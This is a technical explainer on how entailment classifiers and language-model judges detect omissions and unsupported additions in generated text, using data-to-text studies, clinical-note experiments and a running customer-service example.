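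### Dušek and Kasner's check in both directions

In 2020, Dušek and Kasner gave an early and clear account of how to use both directions together. They worked on data-to-text generation, in which a program turns database entries into prose. Each entry is a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (Blue Spice, area, riverside). They count an output as correct if it mentions all the input facts and nothing else.

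Their method has three steps:

1. **Turn the facts into sentences.** A template such as "[subject] is located in the [value]" converts each triple.
2. **Look for omissions.** The whole output is the premise, and each fact is a separate hypothesis. If entailment isn't the most probable label for a fact, the fact counts as omitted.
3. **Look for additions.** All the facts together are the premise, and the whole output is the hypothesis. If entailment isn't the most probable label, the output counts as containing an addition.

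The sentence about taking children to Blue Spice fails both checks because it leaves out that Blue Spice is a pub and adds the claim about children.

Testing the facts one at a time shows which of them the output omits. The third step tests the whole output at once, because Dušek and Kasner had no simple way to split it into separate claims. A failure there shows only that something in the output lacks support.

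They used the MNLI-trained RoBERTa classifier without further training and tested it on two collections of outputs:

- **E2E** contains restaurant descriptions. The test used 13,230 outputs, from 21 systems that each described the same 630 inputs. The reference labels came from a handwritten script that searches for expected phrases.
- **WebNLG** covers a wider range of subjects. The test used 2,230 outputs, from 10 systems and 223 inputs. Crowd workers rated each output from 1 to 3, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as correct.

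Dušek and Kasner wrote eight templates by hand for E2E and took the WebNLG templates from human-written sentences in the training data. The table shows how well the method separated correct outputs from faulty ones. The paper does not report the false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the other three figures.

| | E2E | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Detection rate | 89.5% | 77.2% |
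| Share of flagged outputs that were faulty | 91.0% | 79.6% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | about 5% | about 22% |

The E2E figures fit a test set in which about 346 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty. The method would flag 310 of these and miss 36. It would also flag 31 of the 654 correct outputs, or about 5%. The method chose the right answer out of four (correct, omission, addition or both) for 91.1% of E2E outputs. Accuracy depended partly on the templates, and fell to 87.4% on E2E when the method used the same general template for every fact.

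When the classifier disagreed with the reference labels, the labels were often wrong. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. On WebNLG, they judged the classifier right in 42 cases and the crowd right in 51, with the rest unclear or wrong on both sides. On E2E, they sided with the classifier in 45 cases and with the script in 34. If the WebNLG sample is typical, the method's true accuracy there is about 87%. That estimate may be too high, because they were reviewing their own method and looked only at disagreements, which would exclude any cases where the classifier and the crowd made the same mistake.

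Many of the remaining errors came from strict readings of ordinary language. One restaurant's data included "not family-friendly", and the output called it "adult only". The E2E dataset generally accepts that wording, but the classifier treated it as an addition, because a place can be unsuitable for families without banning children. In another case, the classifier reported an omission because the data named the subject as "Asterix (comicsCharacter)" and the output just said "asterix".

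A smaller test used expert labels and shows how much the writing style matters. Dušek and Kasner ran the method on 400 outputs from one generation system and on 200 descriptions written by people. The published rates imply these counts:

| | System outputs | Human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts detected | 36 of 38 | 50 of 80 |
| Correct texts flagged | 7 of 362 | 30 of 120 |

The human-written texts were more varied. Many errors involved the value "restaurant", which Dušek and Kasner describe as generally noisy in this dataset. When they ignored that value, the detection rate on the human-written texts rose from 62.5% to 97.6%, but overall accuracy rose only from 70% to 76.5%, so many false alarms must have remained. A modern assistant's replies are probably closer to the human-written texts than to the output of a 2020 restaurant system, so the 93.3% for E2E is a poor guide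 to how well this classifier would work on an assistant's replies.

Dušek and Kasner also warn that the full check suits only tasks where the output should mention every input fact. When the writer is meant to choose which facts to include, they recommend checking only for additions, or running both checks on the chosen facts if those are explicitly recorded.

This warning applies to the shop. Suppose its handbook contains 200 facts and a good reply needs three of them. If the checker tests all 200 as hypotheses, it will report 197 omissions. The checker should instead look for omissions against the shop's requirements, because they record which content a reply must include.

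### What newer models have changed

In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) compared Dušek and Kasner's method with newer ones. They trained language models to list the facts a text omits, adds or gets wrong. They made the training examples by altering matched pairs of data and text, for instance by adding a fact only to the data.

F1 was measured for each kind of error on test examples made the same way from WebNLG. A model got credit only if it named the exact triple.

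| Model | Omitted facts | Altered facts | Added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 96.8 | 97.1 | 81.3 |

Both models did worst on additions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can copy an omitted fact from the input, but must find an added fact in the text and write it as a triple. Part of the gap may therefore come from the strict scoring, since a model could find the right addition but word the triple differently.

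The older method did surprisingly well on E2E outputs that people had labelled as missing or adding information. Its F1 was 77.5 for missing information and 31.8 for added information, compared with at most 76.0 and 24.1 for the newly trained models. This doesn't mean that a 2020 classifier is generally as good, because E2E has only seven kinds of fact and, as Efimov-Zhang and colleagues point out, handwritten templates work especially well for it. The scores for added information are also unreliable because the annotators barely agreed about it (0.104 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a separate set of WebNLG outputs, GPT-5.1 and the best trained model both matched human scores for omissions and additions more closely than the older method did.

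In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with two 2026 models as judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The judges checked each triple separately for omissions, but for additions they answered a general question about whether the text contained unsupported facts. The researchers compared the answers with human labels for two systems' descriptions of the same 110 sets of facts.

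One of the systems left out at least one fact in 11 of its 110 descriptions. DeepSeek found 10 of the 11, with 6 false alarms among the other 99, and GLM found 9, with 4 false alarms. Across both systems, 12 descriptions contained plausible details that the data didn't support, and the judges flagged only one of them. The samples are small, and the person who settled disputed labels could see the judges' explanations, which may have favoured the judges. Even so, both studies suggest that models find omissions much more easily than additions when they have a list of the required facts, which the output-to-requirement direction supplies.

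Some recent evaluations check the two directions separately. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) uses one judge prompt for omissions and another for additions, each with an instruction to ignore the other kind of error. Other evaluations check only one direction. The judge in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) marks passages that contradict the data, can't be checked against it or are misleading, but its instructions exclude omissions, so a system could score well by writing very little.

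### How deleting sentences raises a score

The simpler of *SUMMAC*'s two scoring methods shows how this happens. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence news article and a three-sentence summary. The table shows the entailment probability for each pair of article and summary sentences, with the article sentence as the premise.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
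|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The method keeps the highest probability in each column and averages them:

(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67

The article doesn't support the third summary sentence. If the writer deletes that sentence, the score rises to (0.98 + 0.99) ÷ 2 = 0.985. A measure of consistency should go up here, because the deletion removes an error.

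But the score doesn't depend on whether the summary includes everything it should. The fourth article sentence supports nothing in the summary, and removing it from the article wouldn't change the score. If that sentence were a safety warning that every summary had to repeat, omitting it wouldn't lower the summary's score.

Deleting a sentence raises the average whenever that sentence scores below it, even if the sentence is true and required. Deleting the first summary sentence as well would raise the score again, to 0.99. Under this formula, no selection of sentences from a summary can score higher than the summary's best-supported sentence alone. Training on such a score, or using it to select outputs, will probably make the outputs shorter.

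A second score for omissions makes the loss visible. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues calculate both from four counts:

- precision = correct ÷ (correct + altered + added)
- recall = correct ÷ (correct + altered + omitted)

In their example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text states three of them correctly, gives the birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw and omits the year of death. It also adds that Curie moved to Paris and had a husband called Pierre. We can see what happens to the two scores if the writer starts deleting:

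| Version of the text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| additions deleted | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| additions and wrong birthplace deleted | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |

Deleting the wrong birthplace makes precision perfect, although the text still gives only three of the five facts. Recall doesn't change, because the altered fact becomes an omitted one. Recall rises only when the text states more of the facts correctly.

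Swapping the roles of the data and the text swaps the two scores. A fact found only in the text is an addition when the text is the output and an omission when the data are the output.

### Demanding entailment in both directions

Since each direction misses something, a developer might require the output and the requirements to entail each other. But if M(T) ⊆ M(H) and M(H) ⊆ M(T), the two sets are identical, so the two texts are equivalent, meaning they are true in exactly the same situations.

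Equivalence is the right test for a paraphrase. *ALEE* (2026) uses it to help build pairs of sentences that look similar but differ in meaning. A program alters a sentence, and an NLI model then tests whether the original and altered sentences entail each other. If they do, the meaning hasn't changed, and the program rejects the new sentence. Equivalence also suits Dušek and Kasner's task, in which the output must express a fixed set of facts and nothing else.

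The requirement-to-output check uses the four requirements as its premise and flags any claim in the output that they don't entail. It works badly for most requirements. Here are four new versions of the kettle reply, with the result of the check in each direction.

| Reply | Complies? | Output-to-requirement | Requirement-to-output | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will take 14 days." | no, breaks R2 | flag | pass | flag |
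| "Returns are free. Your refund will take 14 days." | no, breaks R2 | flag | flag | flag |
| "Your refund will take 14 days. To reach a person, ring 555-0142." | yes | pass | flag | flag |
| "Returns are free. Your refund will take 14 days. To reach a person, ring 555-0142." | yes | pass | flag | flag |
| **Detection rate** | | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Requiring both directions flags every reply, including the two that comply. No useful reply could pass, because it would have to tell the customer a particular way to reach a person, and R2 doesn't specify one. If the shop put the phone number into the requirement, the third reply would pass, but the fourth would still fail because of the free return.

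Requiring an output to pass the check in both directions flags everything that either direction flags alone, so it never lowers the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. If one direction flags 5% of compliant outputs and the other flags 20%, the combined check flags between 20% and 25%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Demanding equivalence also penalises acceptable omissions. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model trained to give texts a high similarity score when they state the same facts. It scored one summary of a football article at only 0.4492, down from 0.9102 before the training, although experts had given the summary full marks for consistency. The summary was accurate but left out some of the article's details. In the training data, matching texts always kept every fact, so the model learned to treat any missing detail as a difference. The paper describes this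 "omission penalty" as useful for checking that a text keeps every fact, but harmful for judging summaries.

The shop can check in both directions without requiring the reply to be equivalent to the handbook, as long as it compares the reply with a different text each time. To find omissions, it uses the reply as the premise and tests each applicable obligation against it. To find unsupported additions, it uses the handbook and the customer's message as the premise and tests each claim in the reply. The assistant can then mention free returns if the handbook offers them, without repeating the rest of the handbook.

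## Wording and listing requirements so that they can be checked

To find omissions, the shop needs a hypothesis for each of its requirements, worded so that the checker can recognise a reply that complies.

### From an instruction to a hypothesis

An instruction may need up to five changes:

1. **Turn the command into a statement.** "Say that refunds take 14 days" becomes "The reply says that refunds take 14 days."
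2. **Choose whether the statement is about the world or the reply.** "Refunds take 14 days" is about the shop. It may suit a classifier trained on photo captions, while a judge can work with a statement about the reply.
3. **Split joint demands.** "Give the phone number and the opening hours" becomes two hypotheses.
4. **Move any "if" clause to a test on the input.** The customer's message, not the reply, determines whether R4 applies.
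5. **Leave counts and formats to ordinary code.** A program can count words or compare digits exactly. AWS gives similar advice to users of its Automated Reasoning checks, who should use code to test whether a password meets a set of character rules.

For the shop's four requirements, suppose that the safety line number is 555-0199.

| | Test on the customer's message | Test on the reply | The reply passes if |
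|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | none | "The reply says that refunds take 14 days" | it entails the statement |
| R2 | none | "The reply tells the customer how to reach a person" | it entails the statement |
| R3 | none | "The reply promises compensation" | it does not entail the statement |
| R4 | "The customer reports an injury" | a program searches for 555-0199 | the number is there, or R4 does not apply |

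R1 also contains a number, but a text search for "14 days" would wrongly reject "two weeks" and wrongly accept "Refunds no longer take 14 days". The safety line has only one correct number, so a search works well for R4 if the program ignores spaces and hyphens.

Each hypothesis should also make sense by itself. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes grading criteria for model responses. Its checker is given only the response and one criterion, not the original task. "The reply gives the safety line number" would be hard to check there, because the checker isn't given the number. R3 similarly needs a definition of compensation.

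Checking can also go wrong when a text and a policy use different units. In one of Amazon's examples, an employee writes that they have worked somewhere for 2 years, but the policy counts months. The documentation warns that the description "How long the employee has worked" may not be enough for the translating models, and recommends adding that 2 years means 24 months. The shop could likewise add to R1 that "two weeks" is acceptable.

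Dušek and Kasner measured how much wording matters by running their check on the E2E restaurant descriptions twice, first with eight handwritten templates and then with one generic template, "The [relation] of [subject] is [value]." The handwritten templates produce sentences like "Blue Spice is a pub," while the generic one produces "The eat type of Blue Spice is pub."

| | Handwritten templates | Generic template |
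|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged outputs that were faulty) | 0.910 | 0.768 |
| Detection rate | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | about 5% | about 15% |

In 1,000 outputs, about 346 of them faulty, the generic template would catch roughly 6 more faulty outputs than the handwritten templates and raise 64 more false alarms. The difference was proportionally larger on 400 expert-labelled outputs from a single system. The published rates imply that the generic template caught 37 of the 38 faulty outputs and wrongly flagged 66 of the 362 correct ones, while the handwritten templates caught 36 and wrongly flagged 7.

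This is probably because the classifier is less likely to label an awkward sentence as entailed, even when the output contains the fact. Missing these entailments causes false alarms for obligations. It would cause missed violations for prohibitions, because a reply breaks a prohibition by entailing the hypothesis.

Even a template written for a particular relation can fail on some values. One WebNLG template for nationality was "[subject] was [value]", which works for "French" but not for "United States". The WebNLG templates, which came from training data, performed only slightly better than the generic template. Anyone who generates hypotheses from templates should read a sample of the sentences they produce.

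### Splitting joint requirements

Suppose a requirement H demands both A and B. H is true only in situations where A and B are both true, so M(H) = M(A) ∩ M(B). A text T therefore entails H exactly when it entails both parts:

M(T) ⊆ M(A) and M(T) ⊆ M(B)

The other labels follow from the same definitions.

| Label for one part | Label for the other part | Label for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment |
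| entailment | neutral | neutral |
| contradiction | any | contradiction |
| neutral | neutral | neutral or contradiction |

The last row has two possible results because a text can leave each part open and still rule out the combination. "You can have a refund or a replacement, but not both" doesn't settle whether the customer will get a refund or whether they will get a replacement, but it contradicts the statement that they will get both.

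If an output entails every part of a joint requirement except one that it doesn't address, the requirement as a whole is neutral, which hides the partial fulfilment. We can see this by testing R1 and R2 first as a single requirement and then separately.

| Reply | R1 and R2 together | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will take 3 days." | contradiction | contradiction | neutral |
| "Your refund will take 14 days." | neutral | entailment | neutral |
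| "Sorry about your broken kettle." | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| "Your refund will take 14 days. To reach a person, ring 555-0142." | entailment | entailment | entailment |

The joint test gives the second and third replies the same label, but the separate tests show that the second is missing only the contact details. Splitting the requirement doesn't change which replies comply, because a reply must still meet both obligations.

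Whether to split depends on the "and" or "or" in the instruction, and on whether the instruction demands or forbids something.

| Instruction | How to test it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "Give a phone number and the opening hours" | as two obligations | the label does not show which one is missing |
| "Give a phone number or an email address" | as one obligation | a reply with only a phone number causes a false alarm |
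| "Do not promise compensation or a replacement" | as two prohibitions | testing for a promise of both misses a reply that promises only one |
| "Do not offer both a refund and a replacement" | as one prohibition | a reply that offers only a refund causes a false alarm |

Together, the parts also have to cover everything in the original requirement. Someone might split R2 into "The reply gives a phone number" and "The reply mentions the shop's staff". An assistant could satisfy both without giving the customer a way to reach a person, by writing, "Our staff are here on weekdays. For recorded opening hours, ring 555-0170."

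Conditions are easy to lose in the same way. If R4 becomes "The reply gives the safety line number" and nobody records when it applies, the checker will flag replies that leave the number out even when the customer isn't hurt. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) used language models to split software requirements documents into single statements, and told the models to keep every qualifier, condition and limit.

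*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses model-written checklists to train language models, gives an example of good and bad ways to split an instruction into checklist items. The instruction is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A good checklist has separate items for whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the response avoids "travel". One bad item is whether the response mentions Paris and uses three bullet points. It combines two requirements and weakens one of them, since a response would pass even if only one of its three bullet points were about Paris. Another bad item is whether the response is engaging, which the instruction doesn't require. Only the item about each bullet point's subject needs a language model, because a program can count the bullet points and search for the word.

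### Whether models judge the parts and the whole consistently

Logic mostly determines how the labels for the parts relate to the label for the whole, but a model judges each one separately and may give inconsistent labels. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested this on 1,000 pairs from the SNLI test set. They used a language model to split the hypotheses into 3,263 short statements, about three each.

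In one pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand".

| Part of the hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | entailment |
| There are two people who are men. | contradiction |
| There are people cutting. | entailment |
| There are people cutting grass. | entailment |
| There is a method of cutting grass. | entailment |
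| The method of cutting grass is by hand. | contradiction |

The hypothesis is plainly false, but four of its six parts are entailed, so a score based on the share of entailed parts would give it 67%. If a requirement were split this finely, a reply could earn similar credit for meeting trivial parts.

Six language models labelled each whole hypothesis and then its parts. Srikanth and Rudinger counted a model as consistent on a pair if its labels followed three rules:

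- If the whole is entailed, every part is entailed.
- If the whole is contradicted, at least one part is contradicted.
- If the whole is neutral, at least one part is neutral and none is contradicted.

The second rule is slightly stricter than logic requires, because of cases like "a refund or a replacement, but not both". Such cases are probably rare among photo captions.

They also tried ignoring each model's label for the whole and working one out from the parts. The last column of the table shows how often this second label was correct.

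| Model | Correct on the whole (%) | Consistent (%) | Consistent when it labelled the whole entailment (%) | Correct when combining the parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 74.9 |

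The fourth column matters most for obligations, which pass only if they are entailed. When the models labelled a whole hypothesis as entailed, they labelled at least one of its parts as not entailed in 11% to 30% of cases. A model that did this in a requirement check would pass a joint requirement when tested on the whole but fail it when tested on the parts.

For every model, labelling the parts separately and combining the labels gave worse results than labelling the whole hypothesis, partly because errors accumulate. If a model labels each part correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three parts of an entailed hypothesis right only 86% of the time (0.95³). Srikanth and Rudinger also found that splitting produced unnatural sentences, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich", and sometimes made it unclear whether the premise and the part referred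 to the same person.

This is weak evidence against splitting requirements. The hypotheses were short captions that a model could easily judge whole, and splitting them often produced fragments not worth checking. A list of ten disclosures is harder to judge at once, and each disclosure is already a natural sentence. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

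The results also suggest that inconsistency can help identify wrong labels. When a model's label for the whole was correct, its labels for the parts were consistent with it in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 75% when the label for the whole was wrong. A team could test a joint requirement both as a whole and in parts, and have a person review any reply where the results disagree.

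Splitting these short sentences rarely lost information. Srikanth and Rudinger checked 50 of them, and the parts covered everything in 49. The exception was "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city", where no part stated that the movie was in the city. Longer texts are much harder to split without losing information.

### Turning a prose specification into a list

The kettle shop began with a list, but many organisations have only a handbook or a policy document. A person or model has to extract the requirements from it and can leave one out or invent one.

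If the shop's list omits R2 and 100 of the shop's next 1,000 replies don't tell the customer how to reach a person, the checker will miss all 100, however accurate it is. If the list includes an invented requirement to apologise, the checker will wrongly flag every reply that meets the real requirements but doesn't apologise. Errors in the list recur whenever the list is used, so running the check again or using a better classifier won't remove them.

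Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compare model-written lists with human-written ones and define a measure for each error:

- recall = human-written items that the model's list matches ÷ all human-written items
- hallucination rate = items in the model's list that match no human-written item ÷ all items in the model's list

Checking only whether the source supports each statement can make a very incomplete list look good. Ayon and colleagues had models split seven real software requirements documents, totaling 31,454 words, into statements. An automatic score for how well the source supported each statement typically had a median between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1. But the statements covered between 35.6% and 93.5% of the source, depending on the document and model.

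*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) found a similar problem. Its system extracted requirements from informal specifications in which people had already identified 71 requirements. The system found 43 of them (60.6%). Of the requirements it produced, 81.8% at least partly matched a human-written one.

Amazon's tool reports both kinds of error when it turns a source document into policy rules. It breaks the document into numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. A coverage score measures how much of the document the rules represent, and an accuracy score measures how faithfully they represent it. A low coverage score means the document may contain requirements that no rule captures.

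Some requirements don't appear in the specification. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Their annotators included such requirements in their lists, which they wrote before seeing any responses so that the responses would not influence the lists. When judges used lists to predict which of two responses people had preferred, their accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the human-written lists than with model-written ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at checking explicit instructions but poor at working out which unstated ones matter.

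### Why models judge items better than they list them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested this difference on 240 items, each with 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In one version, the model had to list all the words that fit the rule. In the other, it judged the same words against the same rule, one word at a time. A program worked out the exact answers.

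The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at four sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Judging | Listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Larger models did better at both tasks, but models of every size did worse at listing than at judging. The same happened with lists of whole numbers and rules such as "is divisible by 3", where models scored between 0.94 and 1.00 at judging and between 0.66 and 0.79 at listing.

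These models had only one attempt at each list and did not reason before answering. A low reasoning setting removed most of the gap on the word lists, raising GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96. This is probably because reasoning lets a model make the list by judging each word against the rule in turn.

Asking for the rule also worked. The three smaller Qwen models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when they wrote a short program to test whether a word fitted instead of listing the words. However, the models only had to restate a rule that the prompt had already supplied, and a shop's handbook contains no rule that generates all its requirements.

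The advice to state a rule does apply to the wording of a single requirement. Any way to reach a person satisfies R2. If the shop replaced that rule with a list of acceptable channels, such as a phone number or an email address, and forgot live chat, the checker would flag a reply that correctly directs the customer to live chat. A gap in a list of requirements has the opposite effect, because the checker can then pass a reply that it should flag.

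| | An item is missing | An item is wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| List of requirements | missed violation | false alarm |
| List of acceptable ways to meet one requirement | false alarm | missed violation |

### Why reviewers overlook missing items

A reviewer that catches wrong entries in a list of requirements may still overlook missing ones. In the test of draft answer keys from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the wrong entries that the researchers had added but restored only 10% of the valid entries they had removed. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 86% and 15%. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38% of the missing entries but also proposed many unneeded additions.

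The keys in that test listed words with a given meaning, and people can disagree about synonyms, so the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.1 using the exact word rules and showing the model all 15 words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the added entries and restored 64% of the missing ones. But it also proposed removals on 64% of the error-free keys and additions on 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for added entries and 9 for missing ones, though the 9 points are too few to distinguish from zero.

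A reviewer can check whether each item on a list belongs there, but has to think of a missing item before judging it. The reviewers in these experiments were language models, so the ratio may differ for people.

In *WebCoderBench* (2026), a test of AI-built web applications, three language models each draft checklists from a user's request. Human annotators then merge duplicates, delete items that the user never mentioned and that seem unreasonable, and add explicit demands that the models missed.

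Unlike the model that reviewed a key of synonyms, the annotators can compare the checklist with the original request. A reviewer can do the same with a handbook by taking one sentence at a time and deciding whether any item on the list covers it. Models handle a series of such judgments better than an open-ended search for gaps. Tkachenko and colleagues automate the method by having a model break the task into single requirements, mark each as covered, partly covered or uncovered, and write new criteria where needed. The method won't reveal implied requirements, since no sentence states them. It can also fail if the model misses something when it breaks up the task.

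### Testing the list before using it

Programmers face a similar problem when a language model writes tests for their software. Each test specifies what a program should do for a particular input, and the program has to pass all of them.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* had the Qwen models write test suites for 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct programs and 904 faulty ones. The suites rejected 94% to 98% of the faulty programs but also raised false alarms on 58% to 81% of the correct ones. When the same models judged the programs directly, their F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.90.

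Many of these false alarms came from expected results that the model had worked out wrongly, and others came from requirements it had invented. One problem, for example, was to write a function that separates groups of parentheses. The description didn't mention malformed input, but the model's tests required the function to raise an error for it, so the problem's own reference solution failed them.

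Reasoning helped less reliably here than on the word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the F1 score of Claude Opus 4.8's test suites from 0.65 to 0.86. GPT-5.1's score went from 0.56 to 0.48, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both models used a low reasoning setting, so more reasoning might have helped.

The researchers removed most of the false alarms by discarding every test suite that rejected a solution known to be correct. The remaining suites had a false-alarm rate between 1% and 5%, but only 20% to 39% of the original suites remained.

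They could also repair suites by running the correct solution and replacing any wrong expected result with that solution's output. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected about 95% of faulty programs and wrongly rejected 3.6% of correct ones. They wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs written by other families of models, so some tests still depended on how a particular program was written.

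The shop could apply the filter to single requirements by using its list to check replies that a person has approved. If an approved reply fails a requirement, someone should check whether that requirement is invented or badly worded. For example, a compliant reply with no apology would fail the invented requirement to apologise. The approved replies need to vary, because an invented requirement goes unnoticed if all of them happen to meet it.

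To find a missing requirement, the shop needs to check bad replies as well as approved ones, because removing an item from the list never makes a good reply fail. If a person rejects a reply because it gives no contact details, but the reply passes every item on the list, then the list is missing R2.

Tkachenko and colleagues use language models to produce such cases. One model writes a response that meets every criterion on the current list. A second model is given only the task and that response, and checks for anything a good answer would still need. If it finds a gap, another model writes a new criterion to cover it. With R2 missing from the shop's list, the first model could write a polite reply with the right refund time but no contact details. The second model would still have to find the gap, but that may be easier in a complete reply to a particular customer than in a list of rules.

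Their system then removes criteria that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. This makes sense for Tkachenko and colleagues, who want to rank responses by quality, but would be a mistake in a compliance check. A blank reply satisfies R3, the ban on promising compensation, so the system might delete R3, and the checker would then miss every reply that promised compensation.

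## Whether language-model judges notice what is missing

A developer can avoid the work of listing requirements by giving a language-model judge the output and its source and asking whether anything important is missing. Experiments on medical text suggest that judges answer this question badly, but do better when they look for one item at a time.

### Notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes of the kind that AI "scribes" write from consultation transcripts. They needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as a standard, because language models compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each.

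Fox and colleagues had models list the facts that each transcript established and repair the notes to match. They then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, each with a single omission or commission, and paired each copy with its clean original, for 500 pairs in total. The main results use 495 of these pairs, with 293 omissions, 202 commissions and 112 different clean notes.

Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat themselves. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by a panel of models. The omissions therefore come in three degrees:

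- In 150 notes, nothing of the fact remains.
- In 86, a fragment of the original statement remains.
- In 57, the main statement is gone, but another part of the note restates the fact.

The eight judge designs combine three choices. The judge checks only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or also checks whether the note leaves out anything important. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs use the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off.

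Fox and colleagues measured performance in two ways. The first, the paired score, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin. Ties count as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. This score shows whether the judge's ratings contain any information about the error, but in practice nobody has a clean twin to compare against. The second measure is the detection rate and false-alarm rate on single notes.

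| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, commissions | Paired score, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| support only | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| support only | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
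| support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired scores range from 0.79 to 0.94 for commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The low omission scores in the first four rows are unsurprising, because those judges only had to check whether the transcript supports the note, which is the requirement-to-output direction, and a missing fact leaves no claim to check. The omission scores in the last four rows are more troubling, because those judges were told to look for missing information and still did little better than chance.

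### Moving along a curve and lifting it

Asking about completeness raised the simplest judge's detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3%, but its false-alarm rate rose too, from 8.9% to 31.8%.

If the simplest judge had instead kept its original verdicts and flagged a quarter of the remaining notes at random, its false-alarm and detection rates would both have risen to about 32%. The instruction therefore raised detection by about 8 percentage points more than random flagging would have. Even that difference may be due to chance, because when Fox and colleagues combined the repeated runs on each note, the gap between detection and false alarms for the two yes/no completeness judges was only 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors.

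When a judge gives scores, a developer can choose the pass mark, the score below which the judge flags a note. Each pass mark produces one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, and these pairs trace a curve. Raising the pass mark moves the judge along its curve and increases both rates. The judge has to score flawed notes below clean ones more consistently to achieve a higher curve, with more detections at the same false-alarm rate.

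The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen flawed note worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On omissions, the eight designs had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With any pass mark that kept false alarms to 10% or less, the best of the scoring designs detected at most 8.3% of the notes with omissions.

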